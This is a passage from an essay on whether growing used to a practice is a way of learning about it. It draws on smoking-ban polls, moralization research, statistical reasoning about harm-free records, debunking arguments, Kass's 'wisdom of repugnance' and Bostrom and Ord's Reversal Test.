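The 1964 survey came after Terry's report, so it can't show the report's immediate effect. Many places already had restrictions by 1975, which made "fewer places than now" a stricter position, so the true rise was probably larger than 13 points.

The rise in the early 1970s is hard to explain with a simple reasons-tracking account, because it came years before Hirayama's study. But nonsmokers had other reasons. Smoke stings the eyes and makes clothes smell, which people could notice without epidemiological evidence. Minnesota's Clean Indoor Air Act of 1975, which became a model for other states, aimed to protect "the public health, comfort, and environment". *Policies Restricting Smoking in Public Places and the Workplace* reports that by 1986, 80 percent of Americans lived in states with some restriction on smoking, up from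 8 percent in 1971.

A Tobacco Institute paper quoted in SourceWatch's *Public favors smoking restrictions* instead credits the change to campaigns that health charities and federal agencies ran from 1972 to 1977 to make smoking "socially unacceptable". The tobacco industry had an obvious interest in attributing the change to propaganda. Still, a campaign can both give people reasons and signal that others disapprove, and these surveys can't separate the two effects.

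Opinion also did not jump when the first large studies appeared. In Roper polls, support for banning smoking in public places was 51 percent in 1976 and 41 percent in 1982, the year after Hirayama's paper. A Gallup poll found 55 percent support in 1987, after the Surgeon General had endorsed the evidence, but the size of that recovery is uncertain because the pollster changed.

### Bans and beliefs after 1987

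Gallup's *Tobacco and Smoking* gives a more consistent record, because interviewers repeated the same questions for more than twenty years.

| | 1987 | 1990 | 1994 | 1999 | 2003 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in restaurants | 17% | 30% | 38% | 40% | 45% | 59% |
| Ban smoking in workplaces | 17% | 25% | 32% | 34% | 36% | 44% |
| Ban smoking in hotels and motels | 10% | 18% | 20% | 24% | 25% | 36% |

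Support for a restaurant ban rose by 13 points in the three years after 1987, when the official finding on second-hand smoke was recent news, but it rose about as fast between 2003 and 2005, from 45 to 54 percent. The decline in smoking explains little of the overall 42-point rise. Between 1987 and 2010, the share of adults who smoked fell from 30 to 22 percent in Gallup's surveys. Nonsmokers in a 1988 poll were 49 points more likely than smokers to favor a public ban, so moving 8 percent of adults from smokers to nonsmokers would add only about 4 points of support (0.08 × 49).

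Later changes match the evidence less well. Gallup's *Americans Want Smoking Off the Menu at Restaurants* (2010) reports that the share of Americans who thought second-hand smoke a serious danger to nonsmokers rose from 36 percent in 1994 to 55 percent in 2010. Most of that rise came in the late 1990s, but support for a restaurant ban barely changed from 1994 to 1999 and then rose 19 points. Gallup's analysts doubted that growing concern about nonsmokers' health explained the later increase.

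People may have taken a few years to turn a belief about health into support for a law. They may also have gotten used to smoke-free restaurants, in which case familiarity would have favored the ban rather than smoking. But people who ate in these restaurants also learned that they stayed in business.

If familiarity with bans produces support for them, support should have kept rising as bans spread. Route Fifty's *Poll Finds One-Quarter of Americans Believe Smoking Should be Banned* (2018) reports that by mid-2018, 27 states and the District of Columbia had smoke-free laws covering private worksites, restaurants and bars. Yet support for a ban in all public places had stayed between 55 and 59 percent since 2011. Gallup suggested that people may take "all public places" to cover more than they want, such as a ban on smoking while walking down the street. Someone used to smoke-free bars could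 still oppose a ban that broad.

### How a preference becomes a moral issue

People can support a smoking ban without judging smoking wrong. The psychologist Paul Rozin, whose natural-food experiments were discussed earlier, named the change from a matter of taste or prudence to a matter of right and wrong "moralization." Rozin (1997) called smoking the clearest American example at the time and traced the change to the argument that smoke harms bystanders. Once people saw smoking as immoral, he wrote, they felt entitled to criticize smokers, and they seemed more annoyed by smoke in their eyes and perhaps more disgusted by ash and cigarette butts.

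In 1999, Rozin and Singh asked Americans about their emotions and beliefs concerning cigarettes to test whether disgust was linked to seeing smoking as immoral. According to *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019), disgust at smoking predicted calling it immoral more strongly than the belief that smoking is harmful did. There was also some evidence that people who thought second-hand smoke was more harmful were more likely to call smoking immoral.

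A correlation in a single survey can't show whether disgust or condemnation came first. If disgust drives condemnation, that is a problem for the reasons-tracking account, because a bad smell is weak evidence of wrongdoing. But Rozin's description suggests that some of the disgust may have followed the moral judgment.

Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*. They asked 196 Americans how much poor health harms the person who has it, other people and society, and how much they saw smoking as a moral issue. People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived harm to others scored about half a standard deviation higher on moralizing smoking. Perceived harm to oneself made no detectable difference. This fits what happened in the 1960s, when evidence about smokers' own lungs did little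 to turn people against smoking in public.

One weakness of the measure is that it included the statement that unhealthy people tend to act harmfully toward others, and agreeing with that is already partly a moral judgment. An experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. Participants read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. In some versions the illness was highly contagious, and in some Jordan was covered in oozing boils. Contagion accounted for 34 percent of the variation in how much participants treated going to the festival as a moral issue, while the boils made almost no difference.

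Boils may be a poor test of disgust at smoking, because smokers choose to smoke, whereas Jordan didn't choose to have boils. Feinberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which disgusting pictures of abortion strengthened moral conviction about it, while unrelated disgusting pictures did not. *Attitude Moralization*, a dissenting review, draws on two experiments and a field study to argue that moralization is probably rooted in neither intuition nor perceived harm. Psychologists have not settled the question, but there is little evidence that disgust alone can make people see a neutral habit as wrong.

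Feinberg and colleagues' push-pull model allows for both causes. An upsetting video, report or conversation pushes an issue into the moral domain by arousing emotions such as guilt and disgust, and by connecting the issue with principles a person already holds. Rozin had called this connection moral piggybacking. For example, a man who believes it is wrong to poison a child may come to see smoking as wrong when he learns what his cigarettes do to his daughter's lungs. Other forces pull the issue back. People enjoy the habit, don't want to stand out, and find excuses for what they already do. Each new reminder starts the process again from the person's current view.

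Their first study followed students through a psychology course at the University of Toronto whose professor repeatedly discussed animal suffering. The researchers asked the students up to three times during the term how far they saw eating meat as a moral issue. Of the 135 students they could classify, 48 increasingly saw it in moral terms, 40 had done so from the start and 47 hardly changed. Emotions about meat and piggybacking each independently predicted moralization, and students who found meat tastier moralized it less.

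Eating meat was as familiar to these students as smoking was to Americans in 1964. Contrary to the moral repetition effect, repetition did not soften the 48 students' judgments, presumably because each lecture added arguments and information. But the study had no comparison class, and some students may have reported what they thought the professor wanted to hear.

### Did condemnation go further than the evidence?

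Second-hand smoke can't justify condemning smokers who expose nobody else to it. One question in Gallup's trend tables comes close to measuring such condemnation. The share of Americans who said they respected a person less for smoking rose from 14 percent in 1994 to 25 percent in 2011. The question didn't mention bystanders, and by 2011 many smokers had to smoke outside.

Other measures show less growth in stigma. The share of Americans who would be less likely to hire a smoker was 24 percent in both 1990 and 2010. The share who felt unsympathetic toward smokers rose only from 32 percent in 1994 to 37 percent in 2007. Even in 2011, 74 percent said smoking made no difference to their respect for a person. Some of the others may have thought smokers foolish rather than immoral.

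In 2008, 62 percent of smokers called the limits on public smoking justified, while 36 percent felt unjustly discriminated against. Most smokers would probably not call the limits justified if the rules came only from other people's contempt.

Smoking's falling social status may still have made it easier to condemn. Gallup's July 2026 survey found cigarettes and vaping more common among people with lower household incomes, and nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip, more common among people with higher ones. If people look down on a habit because of who has it, they should judge pouches more mildly than vaping even after being told that the health risks are equal. A researcher could test this, but would have to account for pouches releasing nothing into the air.

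Evidence alone doesn't determine how harshly a country judges smokers either. *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?* compares smokers in Denmark and the United States and describes Denmark as lenient toward smoking, even though Danes could read the same medical studies as Americans.

### Vaping and generational sales bans

Electronic cigarettes heat a liquid containing nicotine without burning tobacco. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2018 that smokers who switch to them completely are exposed to far fewer toxic chemicals, though the long-term effects of vaping remain uncertain. Someone who condemns smoking only because of its harms should therefore judge vaping less severely.

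Morning Consult's *Vaping Rates Have Fallen* (2022) reports that Americans were most likely to call cigarettes and vapes equally harmful, and in 2024 Gallup found that majorities considered both very harmful. People may be extending their disapproval of cigarettes to a similar product. They may also be mistaken about the risks, in which case they are responding to a reason, though a false one. Telling them the comparative risks and asking again would help distinguish these explanations. Some would still have a good reason to object, since vaping is most common among the young. In the July 2026 survey, 17 percent of adults under 30 vaped, compared with 1 percent of those 65 and older.

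Several governments have gone further than restricting where people smoke. New Zealand passed a law in 2022 that would have permanently banned tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onward, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before the ban took effect. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Bill, introduced in November 2024, proposed a ban with the same birth-year cutoff. In the Maldives, a ban for people born from 2007 onward took effect in November 2025.

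Supporters of a generational smoking ban argue that most smokers start young and soon become addicted, so letting people start does little for their freedom. Opponents reply that under the British plan a shopkeeper in 2050 would have to refuse a 41-year-old and serve a 42-year-old. Neither argument relies on the claim that smoking is immoral. A smoker who wishes he had never started could support the ban without condemning himself, so support for it is poor evidence of moralization.

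American polls have usually asked whether smoking should be illegal for everyone. Support for this averaged 13 percent from 1990 to 2001 and 21 percent in the two years before Gallup reported on it in 2014. It reached about one in four in 2015, according to Gallup's *Ban on Smoking in Public Retains Majority Support in U.S.*, and was similar in 2018. Most Americans who want to ban smoking in restaurants don't want to outlaw it altogether, which suggests that concern for bystanders still matters more to them than a general disgust at cigarettes.

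### A reply from the defender of habituation

Smoking became much rarer as opinion turned against it, so a defender of habituation could say that Americans condemned cigarettes because they were no longer used to them. Someone who rarely smells smoke may well find it more offensive than her grandmother did.

This reply can't explain how the change began. Support for limiting smoking to fewer places rose by 18 points between 1964 and 1975, while smoking was still common. In September 1974, Roper found that 41 percent of Americans had bought cigarettes in the past week. If the reply were right, young adults, who grew up with the least smoke, should also be the most likely to favor a ban on smoking in public. But in Gallup's surveys from 2011 to 2014, only 46 percent of people under 30 favored one, more than 10 points below older adults. Less exposure may still have contributed to the later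 loss of respect for smokers.

Smoking therefore refutes the claim that exposure is enough to produce approval, and Australians' growing opposition to sex selection also suggests that the claim is wrong. Smoking is still consistent with a weaker claim, that exposure makes people more inclined to accept something but strong enough reasons can outweigh that effect. If so, familiarity might have delayed the turn against smoking without preventing it.

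Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who never quit, and no regulator would let a company introduce a new product that deadly. Yet about three-quarters of Americans would keep cigarettes legal. Part of that tolerance may come from long familiarity. But people also have a reason to treat cigarettes differently from a new product, because banning something that millions of people already depend on would cause withdrawal and smuggling.

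## When growing familiar with a practice is a way of learning about it

A woman who lives next door to an IVF child for ten years gets used to IVF and also learns that the child is healthy, so her familiarity comes with some evidence about IVF, even if she could not name a study.

Acceptance that comes with familiarity can also be a response to reasons. Someone who has grown used to IVF was only habituating if she would have grown used to it just as easily had it been doing harm. Otherwise, her growing ease was a response to evidence, though she may never have put it into words.

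### Liking what has done no harm

Robert Zajonc came to think that the mere exposure effect works somewhat like this. In *Mere Exposure* (2001), he suggested that it could be a form of classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which a dog that always hears a bell before it eats starts to respond to the bell as it does to food. The absence of anything bad regularly accompanies a repeated word or face, just as food regularly follows the bell.

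The main rival explanation is perceptual fluency. *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics* describes a version in which repetition makes a thing easier to perceive, and people prefer things they perceive easily. If that is right, liking a familiar face is not evidence that the person is safe.

The experiments don't settle the matter. *Trait and state anxiety reduce the mere exposure effect* found no link between fluency and the effect, which favors Zajonc. But it found a weaker effect in anxious people, who might be expected to benefit most from learning that something is harmless. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* cites earlier work that found a stronger effect in anxious people. Zajonc also claimed that exposure works even when people are unaware of it. De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Exposure Is Not Enough* by hiding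 images from people's awareness, and found that exposure increased liking only for images people had consciously seen.

Studies of unpleasant things are the most relevant to a condemned technology, and their results count against Zajonc's account. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, people smelled the same odors in six sessions at least a day apart. They came to like neutral and mildly pleasant odors more, but not unpleasant ones, although none of the odors hurt them. Zajonc could reply that smelling an unpleasant odor is itself a bad event.

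Even if he was right, the feeling is a crude sign of safety. He reported that the liking produced by repetition can spread to quite different things that people have never encountered, and they have learned nothing about those things.

### How much an uneventful record proves

Statisticians can say how much a careful person should conclude from a run of cases in which nothing went wrong. Suppose each case independently has a probability *p* of causing some harm. The chance of seeing *n* cases without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is so high that this chance is below 5 percent, the uneventful record would have been a surprise, so we can rule such values out with 95 percent confidence. The highest value that remains is

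*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They gave it for more than 30 cases, since for a single case 3/*n* is an impossible 300 percent and one needs the exact formula.

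The bound assumes that every harm is detected. If only one in a hundred is, the bound applies only to detected harms, and the true rate of harm could be a hundred times higher.

| Uneventful cases | Highest plausible harm rate if every harm comes to light | The same if one harm in 100 comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No limit |
| 100 | 3% | No limit |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

Ten thousand uneventful cases are strong evidence that a practice rarely causes harm, provided people would have noticed the harm. If 99 in 100 harms go unnoticed, 10,000 cases provide only as much evidence as 100 cases in which any harm would be noticed.

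The rule of three also ignores everything people knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example involving a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up better on a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then gave a new one to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's risk.

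But a doctor would already have expected the new agent to resemble the old one. Winkler and his coauthors supposed that she started with an average estimate of 0.15 percent and was 95 percent sure the risk was below 0.75 percent. After the 167 patients, her estimate should fall to 0.022 percent, and she could be 95 percent sure the risk was below 0.11 percent. That limit is about sixteen times lower than the one the rule of three gives for the same record.

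This helps explain how living with the same technology can reassure two reasonable people at different speeds. Someone who regards IVF as ordinary conception in an unusual place expects little harm from the start, and has more reason to relax after a hundred births than someone who regards it as unlike anything before.

### Harms that would not have shown

A Bayesian calculation shows what happens when people might have missed the harm. Let *h* be the probability that someone gives to a feared harm at the start, and let *d* be the probability that, if the fear were correct, the harm would have shown itself by now. Assume there are no false alarms. If nothing has shown itself, the probability of the harm should become

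*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*)

| Chance that the harm would have shown itself (*d*) | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 89.9% |
| 0% | 50% | 90% |

In the top row, an uneventful generation lowers the chance of harm from even to unlikely. In the bottom row, it changes nothing, however many generations pass. When *d* is very small, the evidence can add up if each generation is an independent test, but slowly. At 1 percent, it would take 69 uneventful generations to halve the odds of harm. For practical purposes, no amount of such experience should change anyone's verdict, and a person whose worry has faded under those conditions has grown used to the practice without learning anything about it.

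People can therefore learn from living with a practice only if *d* is reasonably large, which requires, among other things, that any harm be visible and prompt. A pack-a-day smoker smokes about 7,300 cigarettes a year. If each cigarette were a separate trial, a year without apparent harm would limit the risk of each one to about 0.04 percent. But that year provides almost no evidence about lung cancer, which develops over decades of smoking. The cigarettes are also not independent trials, since the smoke from all of them enters the same lungs. Americans who ate GM food unknowingly would not have known what to blame if it had made them ill.

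The harm also has to fall on people who can report it. A patient injured by a treatment can complain or sue, but an embryo or someone not yet born can't. Since people who benefit from a practice are usually free to say so, the record can make the practice look far better than it is.

The reports also need to be independent of one another. Ten thousand neighbors provide close to 10,000 observations if each has watched a different IVF child grow up, but only one if they are all repeating the same reassuring article.

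Some harms also damage the ability to notice them. Paul VI feared that a husband who got used to contraception would stop respecting his wife. Such a husband's own account would be unreliable, because he would see nothing wrong with how he treated her. His wife could still report the harm, so *d* would be well above zero if anyone asked her.

*d* is zero for the moral status of an embryo, because clinics that discard embryos would look the same to their patients, staff and neighbors whether or not an embryo has a claim to protection. Arguments, such as the one about how many naturally conceived embryos die early, can still bear on the question. But forty uneventful years of disposal are not evidence that disposal is permissible, so anyone who came to accept it because "nothing terrible happened" made a mistake.

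### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill thought people could learn about more than safety by trying things out. He wrote in *On Liberty* that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically" (quoted in Lee 2003, *Experiments in Living*). He limited this to conduct that does not injure others and to matters that do not primarily concern them. Within those limits, the people who try a way of life are the ones who suffer if it goes badly, and they can report it. Embryo disposal would fall outside the limits if embryos count as others, which is the point in dispute.

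The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that the model for these experiments was Mill's own life. As Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, Mill's father had raised him on the theories of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good. Mill later had a breakdown that Bentham's theories could neither explain nor relieve, and he took this as a refutation of them. He had been familiar with Bentham's outlook since childhood, and living by it turned him against it. On Anderson's reading, a conception of the good passes the test if it can explain such a crisis and help the person out of it, in terms that person finds compelling.

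Schliesser also describes a larger experiment that would provide much weaker evidence. In the early nineteenth century, Robert Owen ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark according to his principles of housing, education and discipline, and claimed that the results proved those principles universal. The village was very profitable, but Owen didn't share his data, and the villagers learned his principles from an early age. If they approved of how they lived, their approval came partly from his teaching, so their reports were not independent evidence for his principles.

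Anderson's later work addresses this problem by asking who takes part. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she treated the end of slavery as a series of experiments in which Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each had to work out what free labor meant in practice. Freed people disputed the terms others offered them. She concluded that their participation produced more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted from moral argument alone. It also partly corrected racist beliefs about freed people.

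One objection is that people need a standard of success before they can judge the result of a social experiment. A planter who measured success by the sugar harvest might have judged emancipation a failure. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposed judging the process by which norms change instead. If norms change because people discovered something or corrected a bias, there is reason to think the change is progress, even before everyone agrees on the outcome. This approach still needs some standards, since people can disagree about what counts as a bias, but it does exclude changes in which the people burdened had no say.

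Slavery also shows how familiarity can mislead when nobody with power listens. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without scruples. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. The harm was immediate, he saw it at close range, and the people suffering it could speak, but he did not treat what they said as evidence against what he was doing.

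### Getting used to what one cannot avoid

Sometimes people who bear a harm stop reporting it because they have lowered their standards. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called preferences that shift in this way adaptive. His title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that some grapes are sour because he can't reach them. Elster asked why a just society should be guided by what people want if their wants have already adjusted to what they can get.

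The fox who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them has learned nothing about them, but a fox that had eaten a few and found them sour might say the same thing. An observer who heard only the complaint could not tell the two apart. Mongin (1991), discussing Elster, notes that habit and learning "outwardly resemble one another", and gives the example of a farmer who has worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the country. The farmer may know from experience that country life suits him better, or he may be unable to shake off what he grew up with.

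Elster's idea is fairly narrow. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he meant an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have, while other writers use the term whenever people report being better off than their circumstances warrant. The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with this wider problem, in which people who have long been poor or oppressed learn to expect little. One of his examples was a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows, although widows were a severely deprived group. Anyone who took the widows' answers at face value would have concluded that they were doing well.

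People can fall silent in the same way about a new technology when they have no practical way to avoid it. A man who objected to cameras in public places might stop objecting once they are on every street, because minding them would only make him miserable. A survey would record that he had come to accept surveillance. Acceptance is better evidence when people have a real alternative and know what it is like, as married couples did when they had tried both the rhythm method and the pill. Researchers could offer people like the man a neighborhood without cameras at no extra cost and see how many moved, though some would stay for other reasons, such as feeling safer.

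### Valuing something because it is already there

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different connection between time and reasons. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he argued for a bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. One of his grounds was that we should care about particular valuable things, not only about how much value they contain. He also thought that a thing can matter to someone because of her special relation to it, and that people must accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything to their purposes.

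If Cohen is right, people's reasons can change just because time has passed. Suppose a town replaces its rowing boats with a steam ferry. At first, his argument counts against the ferry because the boats it replaced were valuable. Eighty years later, when someone proposes replacing the ferry with a slightly more convenient bridge, the same argument counts in the ferry's favor. A family that opposed the ferry at first and defended it eighty years later would have been consistent, and would have done more than get used to it.

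Critics doubt that Cohen's first ground supports so strong a conclusion. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports Samuel Scheffler's objection that a painter may care about particular paintings, rather than beauty in the abstract, yet be more interested in making new ones than in preserving old ones. O'Brien (2022), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that our judgments about Cohen's own examples fit ordinary theories of value equally well. He offers a cleaner test with two imaginary histories. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and is then destroyed. In the other, it begins to exist at that same moment and lasts forever. Anyone who prefers the second, though the thing exists for equally long in both, seems to see something bad in destruction itself.

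Quigley finds that case too abstract to explain why nearly everyone feels some loyalty to what they have. He bases conservatism on attachment, which grows as we spend time with things and pay attention to them. Losing them hurts, and a person who was always ready to trade everything in for something better would probably be unhappy. On this view, familiarity is part of the reason to keep something, but only for people who are attached to it. A newcomer to the town would not have this reason to save the ferry.

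Cohen's bias toward existing valuable things is also fairly weak. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, note that Cohen allowed a large enough gain to outweigh it. They add that shared history seems to matter more than mere existence. Few people would destroy Michelangelo's *David* to make a slightly better statue, but they would mind losing it much less if he had finished it last week. A technology would therefore gain this protection slowly, and a device that went on sale two years ago would have hardly any.

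Attachment also doesn't show that a practice was ever right. A smoker may be attached to the cigarette he has had with his coffee every morning for thirty years. That is some reason not to take it from him lightly, but it has no bearing on whether he may smoke it next to a child.

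## Whether a verdict formed by habit is discredited by its origin

Suppose a man accepts IVF after years of hearing about it, though he has learned nothing new. A critic could tell him that his opinion is worthless, on these grounds:

1. He judges IVF acceptable only because he has grown used to it.
2. People grow used to a practice whether or not it is right.
3. Someone who learns that a belief came from a process unconnected with its truth is not justified in keeping it on that basis.
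4. So, once he knows where his verdict came from, he is not justified in keeping it.

This is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because the process that caused it does not respond to the truth. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) divides such arguments into a causal premise about what explains the belief and an epistemic premise that this cause is "off track". His simplest example is a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. She may be blameless until she realizes what she is doing, but she can't reasonably keep the belief once someone points it out.

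A strange origin doesn't by itself discredit a belief. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if that were true, readers would still have to judge the views by the reasons Marx gave, since the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had good grounds to believe. Because every belief has causes, a debunker has to show that the cause in question kept reasons from influencing the belief.

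### Would he have accepted it anyway?

Kahane describes a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would still think so if he did the opposite. Her case suggests testing premise 2 by asking whether the man would have reached the same verdict if IVF had been wrong.

When the worry is about the children's health, this is the same test that separates habituation from learning. Premise 2 holds in his case if he would have grown used to IVF even with most of the children seriously ill, and is false otherwise.

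The test is harder to apply to the moral status of embryos. We can imagine sicker children, but if a week-old embryo has no claim to protection, it is hard to say what different facts would have given it one. We can instead ask whether the same process also leads people to accept practices that are clearly wrong. It seems to have done so for John Newton, who took part in the slave trade for years without scruples. If getting used to slavery can make people comfortable with it, the fact that someone has become comfortable with discarding embryos in the same way is no evidence that discarding them is permissible.

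### How far the argument spreads

Natural selection would fail the same test. It favored ancestors who cared for their children and returned favors, and would have done so whether or not these things were good. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used this against realists, who believe that some things are right or valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. If natural selection had no connection with those truths, she argued, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. If the realist says that selection guided us toward the truth, he is making a scientific claim, and it is a worse explanation than the simpler one that ancestors who valued their children's survival left more descendants, whether or not they had perceived a moral fact.

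One reply is that people can reflect on their views and correct them. Street answered that we can assess some of our values only by relying on other values. If they all came from the same source, whatever distorted the values we are assessing may also have distorted the ones we use to assess them.

She added that a similar argument works for any cause of our values that meets two conditions. Its influence must be so wide that treating it as a distortion would put most of our values in doubt, and there must be a better scientific explanation of that influence than that it led us to the truth. Habituation to a single technology doesn't meet the first condition. A man who has grown used to IVF didn't get his belief that it is bad for children to suffer from growing used to IVF, so he can use that belief to check his verdict on it.

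If the critic objects to habit in general, the argument applies to many other verdicts too. Children learn not to hit one another partly by being told not to over and over. Someone who rejects one verdict because it came from habit has to explain why she keeps the others. Kahane makes this objection to philosophers who use evolution to discredit only the intuitions they dislike. Peter Singer, for example, trusts the principle of equal concern for strangers because evolution would not have favored it. Kahane replies that this principle extends a concern for others that evolution did favor, so evolution may discredit it too.

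Street's own solution was to give up realism. On one view she describes, a judgment about what a person has reason to do is true if it would survive if that person tested all their values against one another, regardless of where the judgment came from. Kahane concludes that debunking arguments work only against people who believe in independent moral truths. But learning about a judgment's origin can matter even on the view Street describes. If the man believes that he shouldn't call something right merely because he is used to it, his verdict on IVF might not survive the test once he learns that it came from habit.

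### Revulsion can also come from habit

If the man first recoiled from IVF only because it was strange, he would also have recoiled from a harmless practice that was equally strange. His disapproval then fails the same test as his later approval, so discrediting the approval doesn't justify returning to the disapproval.

Leon Kass, the IVF critic discussed earlier, defended first reactions after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though "not always for the better". But he wrote that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He argued that nobody can fully justify our horror at incest or at eating human flesh, and that we don't distrust the horror for that reason. He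 concluded that the burden of proof lies with anyone who dismisses a widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

Kass also tried to discredit acceptance of cloning by explaining where it came from. He thought films, cartoons and jokes had softened people up to the idea, and he quoted Dostoyevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that "man gets used to everything". He said the revulsion against cloning came from an immediate sense that it violates things we rightly hold dear, not from its strangeness. He supported this causal claim mainly by appealing to the feeling itself. A researcher could test it by describing equally unfamiliar but innocent procedures and seeing whether people recoil from those as well.

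Some of his examples also prove less than he wanted. He included rape and murder among the acts whose horror argument can't fully explain, but we have excellent arguments against both. These examples show that repugnance sometimes agrees with reason, not that it is a better guide. It is unclear whether to trust horror when people can't identify a victim.

Critics have attacked repugnance's record as a moral guide. A reply to Kass on the economics website Econlib (2009) lists vaccination, dissection and interracial marriage among the many things people once found repugnant. Its author still feels faint at the sight of a syringe, but gets the shot if he thinks he needs it. *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, a set of university course notes, adds that some people still find it repugnant to kiss someone of another race.

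A list of mistakes leaves out the times when repugnance was right. It can also be circular, because if we count an old repugnance as mistaken on the grounds that people now accept the practice, we are relying on the acceptance that Kass distrusts. The critics need cases they can check in some other way, and they can point to vaccines, which prevent deaths whether or not anyone is used to them, and to interracial marriage, since the case against it relied on false beliefs about race.

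The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in 2004 that disgust is an especially poor guide for law. She thought it came from a wish to avoid reminders that we are animals and will die, and dominant groups have repeatedly projected it onto others, including Jews, women and gay men. She trusted indignation more, because an indignant person can usually point to a harm that others can assess. Another philosopher, Daniel Kelly, argued in 2011 that disgust evolved to protect people from poison and infection and only later became attached to social rules. Such a system should give many false alarms, since avoiding good food does less harm than eating bad food. Kelly therefore thought we should give disgust no weight in deciding what is wrong.

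Kelly's argument is a debunking one, so it can't show that cloning is permissible. It also applies only to disgust, and an objection to a technology may have other sources. Kass also gave arguments against cloning, including the risk of deformities and the burden on a child of having a genotype that someone else has already lived with.

How much a reaction should count as evidence depends on how well it distinguishes wrong practices from acceptable ones. Suppose people recoil from 80 percent of new practices that are wrong and 40 percent of those that are acceptable. Someone who initially thinks a practice has a 50 percent chance of being wrong should raise that to 67 percent (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)) when she learns that people recoil from it. If people recoil from 80 percent of both kinds, she should stay at 50 percent. The same calculation applies to later acceptance as evidence that a practice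 is acceptable. Nobody knows the real rates, so neither side can just assign the burden of proof to the other.

People who have lived with a practice may know more about its results, but they may also have stopped noticing something that a newcomer might notice. A visitor to an eighteenth-century slave port might have seen the wrong of the trade more clearly than the merchants who lived there.

### Testing for bias toward what exists

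A friend once asked Kass whether he would defend asexual reproduction as natural if humans had always reproduced that way and someone had just invented sex. Kass replied that human life could not have existed without sex, and that sex turns animals toward one another and makes them social. This partly avoids the question. But if he is right about the benefits of sex, the asexual people would have good reason to adopt it, so he isn't defending whatever happens to exist. Still, if he had grown up among them, he might have found sex revolting and thought his revulsion wise.

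In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) turned this kind of question into a method. Their main example is a medically safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Kass wrote mainly about cloning and IVF, but in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, McConnell and Kennett (2016) think he would presumably extend his view to a range of enhancements.

Suppose the average score on an intelligence test is 100 and the treatment would raise it to 105. An opponent says that the overall consequences would be bad, perhaps because people would become more competitive or invent worse weapons. In Bostrom and Ord's Reversal Test, we ask whether it would be better to lower the average to 95. Almost everyone says no. The opponent must then believe that 100 is better than both 95 and 105, and he needs to explain why. Only a few of the possible levels of intelligence can be ones where a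 small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be quite a coincidence if we happened to be at one of them. If he can't explain the coincidence, we have reason to suspect that he prefers 100 because it is the current average.

Someone might defend the status quo because changing it would be expensive. The United States could reasonably keep its system of measurement for this reason, even if the metric system is better. Raising intelligence would also have transition costs, since schools would have to rewrite their lessons. The Double Reversal Test takes these costs into account through a story about poisoned water.

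| Stage | Poison in the water | Treatment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | No | No | 100 |
| An accident poisons the water | Yes | No | 95 |
| Everyone takes the treatment, which is permanent | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Years later, the poison disappears | No | Yes | 105 |

Most people would want the treatment at the third stage, to undo the damage. At the fourth stage, they could keep the average at 100 only by putting poison back in the water or damaging their brains some other way, which seems absurd. But if it is better to let the average rise to 105 than to hold it at 100, it should also be good to go from 100 to 105 today. The schools have to rewrite their lessons in both cases, so anyone who would let the poison disappear already thinks the higher average is worth that work.

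### How an opponent can answer

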